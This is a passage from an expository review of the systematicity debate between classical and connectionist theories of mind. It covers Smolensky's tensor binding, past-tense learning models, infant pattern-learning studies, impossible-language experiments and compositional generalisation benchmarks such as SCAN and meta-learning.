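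A network that represents "John loves Mary" in this way has what it needs to represent "Mary loves John". Smolensky also insisted that the network could weigh many soft constraints in parallel, as connectionists wanted, instead of applying symbolic rules to the grid one at a time. The symbols would still be a useful description of the information. But he had designed the binding by hand, and he thought the learning methods of the time were too weak for a network to learn to represent sentences by itself.

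### The rejoinder

Fodor returned to the argument with the philosopher Brian McLaughlin in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991). They objected first that Smolensky's grids do not really contain their parts. When someone writes "John loves Mary", the word "John" is on the page and can have effects. In a grid built from overlapping patterns, no particular units stand for John. A mathematician can calculate the John pattern from the grid, but Fodor and McLaughlin argued that only what is physically present can influence what a mind does next.

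Their other objection repeated the 1988 charge. A designer can build a network that binds fillers to roles, but can just as easily build one that represents only one of the two sentences. The theory, they wrote, is "absolutely indifferent" between the two designs. Smolensky had shown that a network can be systematic, but they wanted an explanation of why every mind is systematic.

The complaint about missing parts is the weaker of the two. A network's connections can physically multiply the grid by the lover pattern, which makes the John pattern appear on a set of units, where it can affect others. Similarly, a computer can act on a compressed file even though the file doesn't contain the word "John" in readable form. But if it doesn't matter how a system stores the parts, as long as it can retrieve and use them, then Smolensky's network starts to look like an unfamiliar kind of symbol system,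 which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted for any network that succeeded.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, thought the dispute was misdirected because connectionists did not reject structured representations and had tried many times to put them into networks. Other network designs followed Smolensky's, but neither side changed its position much. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity without classical machinery. In 1997 Fodor published another rebuttal of Smolensky, whose vectors by then encoded classical tree structures.

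### Do symbols guarantee systematicity?

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa asked whether classical theories pass the test that Fodor and Pylyshyn had set for networks. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his argument in detail. He imagined a machine that writes sentences from the words John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the three reversed. The machine is a classical system, because its sentences have parts and their meanings depend on those parts and their order. Yet it can write a sentence without being able to write the reverse, which classical systems were supposed to rule out.

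A grammar whose rules apply to their own results can still produce "John loves Mary" without producing "Mary loves John". For example, one rule could make "John loves Mary" a sentence, and a second could make a new sentence by putting "it is not the case that" in front of any sentence. These two rules produce infinitely many sentences, but none of them means that Mary loves John.

Aizawa compared the dispute to one in astronomy. Seen from Earth, Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could match this only by adding an assumption that tied the two planets' motion to the Sun's. In Copernicus's system it follows from the fact that both planets circle the Sun inside the Earth's orbit. Connectionists who add an assumption to make networks systematic are in Ptolemy's position, and so are classicists who add one to exclude the gappy machine.

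The best defence of the classical side is that its systems are systematic by default, though not by necessity. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, point out that to block "Mary loves John", a programmer must divide the names into those that may come first and those that may not. This makes the rule longer, and the added complexity needs its own justification. They also report that Phillips and Wilson, dissatisfied with this defence, used category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to define the symbolic theories that must be systematic.

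Appealing to defaults shifts the question from necessity to simplicity, and Smolensky's account does well on simplicity too. A network that binds by multiplication needs extra machinery to block one of the sentences. Smolensky still has to explain why a brain would bind by multiplication, but classicists also have to explain why a brain would have a grammar that treats all names alike. So I think Aizawa's objection removes most of the advantage that Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, though it does not show that networks explain systematicity.

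Eponon and colleagues apply Aizawa's comparison to current AI. They argue that techniques such as chain of thought and training on human feedback are modern versions of Ptolemy's extra assumption, added to an architecture that does not itself require systematic behaviour. But an added assumption is a flaw only in an explanation, which is supposed to show why something had to happen. Engineers who want a systematic machine can add whatever works, and a particular trained network can behave systematically even if its architecture does not guarantee it.

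### How systematic people are

Other critics attacked the premise that thought is systematic. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, notes that some denied it and some said they did not understand it, and he defends it at length. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves admitted that it is uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are. For example, knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that he died.

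Smolensky had suggested that even ordinary words change meaning with context, so that a network would represent coffee differently in "can with coffee" and "man with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time, and they saw no notion of similarity in meaning that would guarantee its validity.

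People also reason less systematically than a logic program does. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that people's knowledge of the world interferes with their judgements of whether an argument is valid, and that language models have the same weakness. The usual defence is that having an ability is different from using it on a given occasion. In an example from Goodale and Mascarenhas, someone who once had an unpleasant experience with a man called Bill may react oddly to a sentence about a Bill and still be fully able to understand it. This defence is reasonable, but connectionists can also use it for some of a network's errors. None of these cases involves a fluent speaker who understands "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", so the core of the premise still holds.

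### Symbols as the problem, networks as the process

Large language models have changed what the argument is about. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that, if connectionism was true, gaps in ability "should proliferate arbitrarily". They guessed that networks might be good at drawing statistical inferences, but doubted that much of thinking consists of that. Language models first learn the statistics of text, and they handle both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" without trouble. Fodor and Pylyshyn's guess was about minds, but as an estimate of what machines trained this way could do, it was much too low.

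Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the behaviour that once counted as evidence for symbols in the head no longer does, because networks now produce it too. In one of their examples, about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had a grammatical structure not found in its training data, and most of its new sentences were still grammatical. They acknowledge that gaps remain, since changing spelling or capitalisation can still alter a model's behaviour unexpectedly.

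Their proposal relies on a distinction made by David Marr, who studied vision. One can explain bird flight by aerodynamics, which shows why wings of a certain shape produce lift, or by feathers and muscles, which show how a bird does it. Marr separated three levels:

- the computational level, which states the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution looks like
- the algorithmic level, which describes the representations and steps that the system uses
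- the implementation level, which describes the physical parts

Griffiths and colleagues put symbols at the computational level and networks at the algorithmic level. A grammar specifies exactly what a listener has to work out from "John loves Mary", or from the same sentence with any other two names. The listener's mind solves this problem approximately, using processes more like those of a neural network. Describing what the network approximates still requires symbols, especially since the successful networks were trained on text, computer code and mathematics, all of which symbolic systems produced.

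This view differs from the fallback position Fodor and Pylyshyn offered connectionists, in which mental processes work on symbols and a network perhaps serves as the hardware underneath. Griffiths and colleagues use the network to describe the mental processes themselves and the symbols to describe the task.

Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that a model can behave correctly without explaining the behaviour. They imagine minds whose language has only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where R is a relation such as loving. The most efficient way to build such a mind may be to store the four sentences as a list. It would behave perfectly, but a list could just as well have three entries, so it doesn't explain why every one of these minds has all four. Analysing the sentences into a, b and R does explain this. They direct this criticism at meta-learning for compositionality, a method that trains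 a network on many small artificial languages. Its inventors say it meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

The example works only because the language is tiny. With 1,000 names and 100 relations, there are 100 million sentences of the form aRb. A learner that has seen one million of them and understands the other 99 million cannot be using a list. Success on new combinations therefore shows something about the learner's internal structure, but that structure could be a set of symbols, a grid like Smolensky's or something nobody has described yet.

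The two papers are also closer than their titles suggest. Goodale and Mascarenhas allow that the four-sentence mind might run on a list, as long as some level of analysis captures the pattern and explains it, and Griffiths and colleagues offer such a level. They disagree about whether a description of the task can explain a fact about the mind. If people think systematically because they learned a systematic language, someone still has to explain how language came to be systematic, given that human minds made it. And if Fodor and Pylyshyn were right to bet that animals also think systematically, training on language could not explain that. A connectionist could answer that the world itself is systematic, since wherever squares can be larger than triangles, triangles can be larger than squares, and that any learner that models such a world well will become systematic too.

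Griffiths and colleagues accept that deciding whether symbols also belong at the algorithmic level will take new kinds of evidence, including a better understanding of what happens inside networks. A network's errors are a good source of evidence. If a network implements a symbol system exactly, the symbolic description should predict everything it does except when the hardware breaks down. If the network only approximates a symbol system, it should also make mistakes that depend on things the symbols leave out, such as how often two words occurred together in its training data.

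## Experiments on how children and networks learn language

The most closely studied mistakes in this dispute are those small children make with the past tense. A child learning English often says "went" at first, then mixes it with "goed" for a long period before settling on "went". Adults don't say "goed", so many linguists took the error as evidence that the child had found the rule "add -ed" and was applying it too widely. Jean Berko's 1958 experiments also suggested that children learn such a rule, because children taught the invented verb "rick" tended to say "ricked" for the past tense. Connectionists set out to produce the same mistakes, in the same order, with a network that contained no rule.

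### The model of 1986

Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), described a network that took the sounds of a verb's stem and produced the sounds of its past tense. A word is a sequence, but a set of input units has no order, so they cut each word into overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" became start-k-ay, k-ay-m and ay-m-end. Each input unit stood for a combination of features in three neighbouring sounds; one, for example, came on for any vowel between two consonants that close off the mouth, as in "came". The network had 460 such units for the stem and 460 for the past tense, with an adjustable weight from each stem unit to each past-tense unit, 211,600 in all. It had no hidden units and learned by Rosenblatt's perceptron procedure.

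Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their network for ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. Then they added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 rounds. They kept 86 rare verbs for testing.

The network did well on the common irregular verbs until training included the 410 new verbs. Its performance on the irregulars then dropped, and for about twenty rounds regularised forms such as "gived" were stronger than the correct ones, because hundreds of regular verbs all pushed the same weights towards a final "d" or "t". Once the network made few errors on regular verbs, most of the remaining corrections came from the exceptions, and by the end it made almost no errors on the full set of 420. Like preschoolers, it regularised verbs like "blow" most often and verbs like "feel" and "catch" least.

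On the 86 new verbs, the network got over 90% of the sound features right, where guessing would get 50%. Whole words were harder. Of the 72 new regular verbs, it gave only the correct form for 48, the correct form alongside a rival for 12, only wrong forms for 6 and no definite answer for 6. It also produced "wept" and "clung" for irregular verbs it had not been trained on. Rumelhart and McClelland took these results to support their view that behaviour can be regular without anything applying rules. On their account, a child doesn't have to work out what the rules are, "nor even that there are rules".

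### What Pinker and Prince objected to

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince pointed out that the model's dip began exactly when the share of regular verbs in its training data jumped from 20% to 80%. They checked the speech records of four children and found no such jump. Regular verbs made up about half of each child's verbs at every stage. Plurals are stronger evidence, because most common English nouns have regular plurals and no child goes through a mostly irregular phase. Yet a boy called Adam used a correct irregular plural long before he got it wrong. He said "feet" nine times, starting at the age of two, before his first "foots" at nearly four.

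So the network's accuracy on irregular verbs dipped for a reason that does not apply to children, and it fell further than children's does. Gary Marcus, Pinker and colleagues reported in 1992, from the speech of 83 children, that the typical child regularised only about 2.5% of irregular past tenses.

Pinker and Prince counted 24 of the 72 new regular verbs as failures because they included the 12 for which the network produced rival answers. Their count is fairer for a model of what adults know, since no adult hesitates over the past tense of "jump", one of the verbs for which the network produced no answer. Some of its errors were also unlike anything people say, such as "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured". Pinker and Prince traced this to the lack of a symbol that can stand for any stem. A rule can copy the stem and add an ending, but this network had to learn from examples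 how to reproduce each feature of each sound.

Another objection was that a network that receives only sounds must treat "ring" and "wring" as one verb, although their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". People also say that a batter "flied out" and that an army "ringed the city", because these verbs come from nouns and so take the regular ending whatever they sound like.

These objections are less general than Pinker and Prince made them seem. Most concern the coding by triples, the lack of hidden units or the choice of sounds as the only input, all of which a later network could change. Pinker and Prince sketched a simple rule-learning program that keeps several candidate rules, strengthens each one when a verb fits it and lets them compete. Such a program would also pass through a phase of saying "speaked". If both rule-learning programs and networks can produce these childish errors,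 the errors alone are not evidence for rules over networks, or the reverse.

### Words and rules

Pinker and Prince proposed two mechanisms. People store irregular past tenses in memory, where similar words reinforce one another, and form regular ones with a rule that adds the ending to any verb stem. A stored form blocks the rule, so in later versions of the theory a child says "goed" when she fails to recall "went" in time. Experiments with invented verbs gave the proposal some support. English speakers accept "splung" as the past of "spling", which resembles "cling" and "string", but not "nust" as the past of "nist". Resemblance did not seem to matter for the regular ending, which speakers added as readily to the odd "ploamph" as to the ordinary "plip".

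McClelland and Patterson derived three predictions from the rule-based theory in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*. Children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, the ending should apply uniformly regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to disrupt the rule separately from memory. Connectionists predicted the opposite on each point.

Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes tested the uniformity prediction in 2003 by asking people for the past tenses of invented verbs. People were more confident in the regular ending when similar-sounding real verbs were more reliably regular. This result counts against a single rule that ignores sound. But Albright and Hayes explained it with a symbolic model, which learned many explicit rules, some broad and some narrow, and gave each a confidence score.

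English is a poor test of the difference between a default rule and a common pattern, because the past-tense ending "-ed" is both. German plurals separate the two. They take several forms, none of which covers a majority of nouns, and fewer than one noun in ten takes "-s". Yet Germans use "-s" for surnames, abbreviations and many borrowed words. In 1995 Marcus, Pinker and colleagues had German speakers rate plurals of invented nouns, and "-s" fared better when the noun sounded unlike any German word or served as a name. A network that only extends the most frequent pattern should fail to reproduce this result. Connectionists answered that nouns in "-s" have no typical sound, so a learner that relies on similarity might still use "-s" for a noun unlike any it knows. Ulrike Hahn and Ramin Nakisa reported in 2000 that such learners predicted the plurals of real German nouns better without an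 added default rule than with one.

### Modern networks and invented words

Thirty years later, Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, tried an encoder-decoder, in which one network reads the stem sound by sound and a second writes the past tense in the same way. Unlike the old model, it doesn't need triples. They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and trained on 80%. The network learned nearly all of its training verbs and got about 99% of the unseen regular ones right. It regularised most of the unseen irregular verbs ("throwed"), as people tend to do with a verb they don't know, and it produced no blends like "ated".

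Kirov and Cotterell kept the training data constant and found no overall dip in accuracy, but the network did waver on individual verbs. For "cling", it went from "clinged" to "clung" and back several times before it settled, and researchers have observed such wavering in children. Homophones remained a problem, although marking the input to show which word is meant would solve it.

A model of people must do more than handle real verbs accurately, so Kirov and Cotterell also tested their network on Albright and Hayes's invented verbs. They compared the network's probability for each form with how often people produced it, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The network scored 0.48 on regular forms and 0.45 on irregular ones, compared with 0.35 and 0.36 for Albright and Hayes's rules.

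That result came from a single trained network. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained twenty with different random starting weights. All learned the real verbs, but the correlation between their answers and people's ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 on regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 on irregular ones. Corkery and colleagues then treated fifty networks as fifty participants and pooled their answers. The pooled answers matched people's better on regular forms and worse on irregular ones, and the old rule-based model matched people best on six of eight measures. Stopping training early gave a closer match, but at that point the networks got only 6.5% of the real irregular verbs right.

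McCurdy and colleagues updated the German test in *Inflecting when there's no majority* (2020). They collected new plurals from German speakers, whose answers varied considerably. Two endings appeared more often on odd-sounding nouns, as a default ending should. The encoder-decoder applied the ending that people used most to new nouns, but its answers didn't vary as people's did, and it didn't treat odd-sounding nouns differently. So the 1995 objection still held for this kind of network.

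Large language models learn inflection as a by-product of predicting text. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) compared them with native speakers on the plurals of thirty invented words in each of Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The number of speakers predicted the models' accuracy better than grammatical complexity did. Children master the plural in all four languages, regardless of how many people speak them. Because the researchers made each word by changing the first consonant of a real one, a model could copy the real word's plural, so the test can't show whether it uses a rule.

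In 2025, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the language model GPT-J forms new words by rule or by comparison with stored words. They had it turn invented adjectives into nouns ending in "-ity" or "-ness". For types of adjective where English usage is divided between the two endings, a model that compares new words with stored ones predicted GPT-J's choices much better than a rule-based model did. Pinker and Prince thought people also treat irregular verbs by comparing them with stored words.

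*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tested transformers on a pattern in Spanish verbs. "Pongo" (I put) shares its stem with subjunctive forms such as "ponga" and "pongas", but not with "pones" (you put). In an earlier experiment, 107 Spanish speakers saw two forms of invented verbs with a changing stem, such as "bus-" and "but-", and supplied a third. The transformers learned the pattern in real verbs, but none extended it to the invented ones as the speakers did.

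Networks can inflect words, which many linguists had doubted, but their guesses about new words still differ from people's. Seidenberg and Plaut looked back at the debate after 25 years and found it unclear who had "won", though the idea that learners track the statistics of language had spread through the field. Even a closer match between networks and people would not have settled the debate. McClelland himself warned in 2009, in a passage that Guest and Martin quote, that a good fit never shows a model to be the true explanation.

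### Seven-month-olds and repeated syllables

Schoolchildren and adults have had years to learn from examples, so Marcus tested infants. In 1999 he and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-syllable "sentences". Some infants heard an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and others an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". The test sentences used only new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and the researchers timed how long each infant looked towards a flashing light while a sentence played.

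Each of the three experiments tested sixteen infants. In the first, fifteen looked longer when the sentence broke the pattern they had heard. The second used syllables chosen so that the infants could not rely on a familiar sequence of sound features, and fifteen again looked longer when the pattern was broken. Infants could still have told the patterns apart by noticing only whether a syllable came twice in a row, so the third experiment compared AAB with ABB, which both contain such a repeat. All sixteen looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern.

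Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules over variables, such as "the third item is the same as the first". They argued that a standard network that predicts the next syllable could not learn such rules. If each syllable has its own unit, training on "ga" and "ti" does not change the weights for "wo" and "fe". Hinton's family network had the same difficulty with a newborn relative.

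Connectionists replied with several networks. Jeffrey Elman first trained one on many different syllables to report whether each was the same as the last, and it then carried the patterns over to new syllables. Marcus objected that the training signal supplied the notion of sameness that the network was supposed to discover. Thomas Shultz and Alan Bale coded syllables by properties of their sounds, so that new syllables activated units already trained on other syllables. Their network matched the infants' results, but Marius Vilcu and Robert Hadley tested it more widely in 2005 and found that it had largely failed to learn the patterns.

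The infants' ability may also be narrower than "rules over variables" suggests, since they could pass the test with only a built-in sensitivity to repetition and where it occurs. A 2019 review by Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues, covering 63 experiments and 1,318 infants, found that infants were most likely to learn such patterns from material that means something to them, such as speech. A general device for handling variables ought to work on any material.

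### Languages that no one could speak

Pinker and Prince also objected that the 1986 model could learn to reverse a word, turning "brag" into "garb", as easily as it could learn to copy one, though no human language forms words by reversal. In 2023 Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made the same complaint about ChatGPT in the *New York Times*, writing that such programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". A model without human limits can't explain why human languages take the forms they do, however good its English is.

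Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 100 million words of English and on altered versions of the same text. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence, at random or by a fixed scheme. In others they reversed the word order, or put the marker for a singular or plural verb exactly four words after the verb. No known language places anything by counting words. The models learned the altered languages less well than English, and random shuffling hurt them most.

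Random shuffling is weak evidence, because it destroys information that any learner would need. The gap was much smaller for the counting rule, which is the more interesting case. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues had compared this rule with the wrong control. Their control language put the marker directly after the verb, a position that can also be found by counting. Linguists claim that people prefer rules based on phrases, such as "at the end of the phrase that contains the verb", and the experiment included no such rule.

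Later studies went both ways:

- Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the test to twelve languages. GPT-2 mostly told real languages from impossible ones, but it did not separate word orders that occur in the world's languages from ones that don't, as long as phrases stayed intact.
- Tianyang Xu and colleagues (2025) altered English and Japanese more subtly, to give them unlikely but not impossible word orders. Their models were often slower to learn these versions, though on some measures they caught up.
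- Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025) used more languages and more alterations, and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible version as easily as the real one.

"Equal facility" is thus wrong for badly scrambled languages and close to right for many of the subtler ones, at least for small models of this type. Evidence from humans is also limited, because nobody can raise a child on an impossible language. In a 2003 brain-imaging study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, German-speaking adults learned real rules of Italian or Japanese and invented rules that no language has. Activity in Broca's area, a region involved in language, grew over time only for the real rules. Since the adults learned the invented rules too, a network's learning speed may be the wrong thing to measure.

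### How much language a learner needs

The clearest difference between children and language models is the amount of language they learn from. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner needs 10 to 100 million words, while developers routinely train large models on trillions of tokens. At 10 million words a year, a child would need 100,000 years to hear a trillion. Griffiths and colleagues add that models trained on only as many words as a child learns from are much less impressive.

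Part of the gap arises because large models also learn law, chemistry and programming from their training text, and no child learns those by the age of six. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, limited entrants to 100 million words of training text and tested grammar and general understanding of text. On these tests, the winning design outperformed models trained on trillions of words, so much of English grammar can be learned from about as many words as a person encounters. But the winner could not hold a conversation as a six-year-old does, and it read the same text many times, which no child does.

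Griffiths and colleagues argue that the gap shows that language models lack human inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some conclusions over others. Babies seem to be born with a tendency to track objects and look for causes. This supports the view that people start with more than a blank network, but these biases need not take the form of symbols or grammatical rules.

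Children also learn words while looking at what the words refer to. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of six and 25 months, and on the speech the child heard. Given one of 22 words, the network chose the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did this with no built-in knowledge of language and a small fraction of one child's experience. The experiment tested only words for visible things, whereas a child of that age is already starting to put words together.

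## Experiments on familiar parts in new combinations

Children who can put words together can understand familiar words in combinations they haven't heard before. A child who has learned "skip" can follow "skip twice" straight away. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation when they measure it as behaviour on a test, and since the late 1990s they have tested many kinds of network for it. The results can show whether a trained network lacks an ability that a simple rule would provide, but they can't settle Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why minds are systematic.

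### Copying odd numbers

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Gary Marcus (1998) trained a network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units to copy ten-digit binary numbers, a task that a one-line rule solves. After training on all 1,024 such numbers, the network copied every one. Marcus then trained it only on the even numbers, whose last digit is always 0. Given ten 1s, it now output nine 1s and a 0. Adding hidden units or layers, or changing the learning rate or the order of examples, made no difference. Adults who had seen a similar list of even numbers consistently copied the final 1.

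The network failed for the same reason that such networks could not handle the infants' new syllables. The last input unit was off in every example, so its weights never moved from their random starting values. The weights into an output unit change only according to that unit's own error, so the nine units that had learned to copy did not help the tenth, which had learned only to stay off. Marcus called this property training independence. He agreed that the network's answer was reasonable, since no example ended in 1, but people answer differently.

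A network that has seen most of the even numbers can often copy the rest, because both digits have appeared in every place that varies. It has trouble when a number contains a value that never appeared in that place during training, which Marcus described as lying outside the "training space". He predicted that more examples of the same kind would not help, so a network that had learned "an X is an X" for 999 words would still fail on the thousandth. Broader training did not help either. After he trained a network to copy all the numbers and then to reverse the even ones, it still could not reverse the odd ones.

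Marcus accepted that some networks can follow rules. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (Marcus, 2003), he described a network with a single input unit that represents the entire number, joined by one connection to a single output unit. With a connection weight of 1, the network copies any number, and it can learn this weight from a few examples. He argued that such a network implements a rule, so it offers no alternative to rules. His prediction applied to networks that spread a variable over many units and train each connection separately.

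Transformers avoid part of this limit because they apply the same weights at every position in a sequence, so learning to copy a 1 in one position can help them copy a 1 in another. But a token that never occurred in training is as new to a transformer as the final 1 was to Marcus's network.

### "Jump" and "jump twice"

By 2017 encoder-decoder networks, the design that Kirov and Cotterell applied to verbs, were the best machine translators available. They regularly translated sentences that nobody had written before, which seemed to refute the critics. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a test called SCAN to find out what kind of novelty these networks could handle. A network reads a command in simplified English and writes the matching actions. For example:

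jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" means to turn left twice before acting, and "around left" means to act after each of four left turns. The 20,910 commands are made from 13 words and call for six different actions. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tried 180 network designs, training each five times from different starting weights.

When they held back a random fifth of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of them right. Even with only 4% of the commands for training, one network got about 93% of the others right. Lake and Baroni stressed that this was a real success, since every test command was new. They then held back commands more deliberately:

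- For the length test, they trained the networks on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that need 24 to 48. The best design scored 20.8%. Telling it how long each answer should be raised this to 60.2%.
- For the new-verb test, they trained the networks on "jump" by itself and on every combination of "walk", "run" and "look". The best design got 1.2% of the combinations with "jump" right.
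- The same test with "turn left" as the new command gave 90.3%.

The difference between "jump" and "turn left" reflects what the networks had seen in training. The action LTURN appeared in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP appeared in only one answer. JUMP therefore resembles Marcus's untrained output digit, although the JUMP output had been active during training. Even the successful networks made strange mistakes. One answered "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

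Adding examples helped gradually. With eight combinations of "jump" in the training data, the best network got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A system applying a rule would have got either all of them right or none. Lake and Baroni found the same weakness in a small English-to-French translator. They showed it "I am daxy" with its translation 1,000 times, and it then translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy" correctly.

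In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found that SCAN, which Baroni had helped to create, does not always measure the kind of generalisation it was meant to measure. When they reversed the task, so that a network had to recover the command from the actions, networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well.

### Breaking the command into parts

In 2022 a language model got almost all of the length test right without being trained on it. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) put worked examples in the prompt of a version of GPT-3, without changing its weights. Eight examples showed how to split a command into parts, and another 14 showed how to turn short commands into actions. For example, "look around right thrice and walk" is split into "look right", "look around right",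 "look around right thrice" and "walk". The model solved the parts in order, with its earlier answers in view, and got 99.7% of the length test right. The same model scored 16.2% when it had the 14 examples but did not split the commands.

The low score without splitting makes it unlikely that the model had memorised SCAN from the internet. It also shows how much the researchers contributed by choosing 14 examples that covered the meaning of every word and by supplying the method of splitting. Lake and Baroni had asked whether a network could find the rules in data, whereas Zhou and colleagues showed that a model could apply rules that people had laid out for it, as programmers lay them out for a symbolic program.

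The model wrote its long answers in a shorthand such as "LOOK" * 2, which a short script expanded. In a separate test, the model expanded the shorthand itself and was correct 99.7% of the time. Its 13 errors in the length test included an arithmetic mistake. "Run around right" means four right turns, each followed by a run, so "run around right thrice" should repeat that pair 12 times, but the model wrote 9.

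Accuracy still fell with length on another of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, joining the last letters of the words in a list. After two examples, the model got 94% of four-word lists right and 74% of twelve-word lists. Nearly all its errors came from dropping or doubling a letter, so it applied the right method but made more slips as the list grew.

### Training a network to learn new words

Lake and Baroni had suggested in 2017 that a network might discover general rules if it practised on many small languages that follow similar ones. They tried this in 2023 with a method they called meta-learning for compositionality. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used invented words that stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. A learner sees 14 examples, such as these:

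- "dax" → red, "wif" → green, "lug" → blue
- "dax fep" → red red red
- "wif blicket dax" → green red green
- "dax kiki lug" → blue red

The learner has to work out that "fep" repeats a colour three times, "blicket" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" therefore means blue green red green. A fourth colour word, "zup", appears only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN, and the test commands combine it with the operations.

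The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights, far fewer than a typical language model has. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 such puzzles, each with newly generated rules and newly assigned words. Because "dax" meant red in one puzzle and something else in the next, storing its meaning in the weights was useless. The network had to learn to infer each word's meaning from the examples and apply the operations to it. Each word also served in many roles during training, so no word was untrained in Marcus's sense.

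Twenty-five people did the same task without any practice puzzles. They gave the rule-based answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any in the examples. When the network gave its most probable answer to each question, the best of the trained versions got everything right. When it picked answers at random in proportion to their probability, it scored 82.4% overall and 77.8% on the longer ones. Its errors often resembled people's. For example, both sometimes translated each word as one circle, even when the word was an operation. This resemblance is weak evidence, because Lake and Baroni had mixed errors of these types into the training answers at about the rate people made them.

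They also applied the method to SCAN by repeatedly swapping the meanings of its words during training. The table shows the result alongside the earlier ones.

| Method | New verb "jump" | Longer action sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Best networks of 2017 (Lake and Baroni) | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Prompting with split commands (Zhou and colleagues) | at least 99% | 99.7% |
| Meta-learning (Lake and Baroni) | 99.8% | 0% |

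Meta-learning solved the new-verb test but failed the length test completely. Lake and Baroni described length as a matter of productivity, largely separate from systematicity, and left it to future work.

### The retest

Goodale and Mascarenhas criticised this method on philosophical grounds and also tested it. They used the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on rule-based answers and had reported as perfectly systematic. They kept the original examples, generated 100 new test commands at random, and tried each command under every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of the commands correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

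The network could interpret "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", but it often failed when the first word was changed to "dax". If "dax" is red and "zup" yellow, the answer is three yellows followed by red, yellow, red. The network gave the intended answer for 46% of the colour assignments, or 64% if the examples came in a shuffled order. Its accuracy also depended on which colour the new word stood for, from 62% for green down to 16% for yellow, although the rules treat the two colours alike.

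Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed "fep" to mean other numbers of repetitions. In training, the result of an operation had always been two to eight circles long. The network handled rules that repeat a colour two to eight times, though less well as the number rose, and it failed with nine. It also failed with one, where the operation does nothing. Even when the examples included the question's command and its answer, so that the network only had to copy, it failed outside the two-to-eight range. The ninth circle lies outside this network's training space, much as the final 1 lay outside that of Marcus's network. But the failure with one circle needs another explanation, since the network had produced single circles many times.

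Goodale and Mascarenhas also retrained the network without any rules that give four circles. It could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though it had practised with three and five. A person who understands "three times" and "five times" also understands "four times".

Woydt and colleagues separately found that success on the original test puzzles may have needed less generalisation than it seemed. Apart from the choice of words and colours, 179 of the 200 validation puzzles reused a combination of operations from training. The network got only 41%, 52% and 54% of the questions right on its three worst puzzles, and in one of them it regularly mistook "twice" for "thrice".

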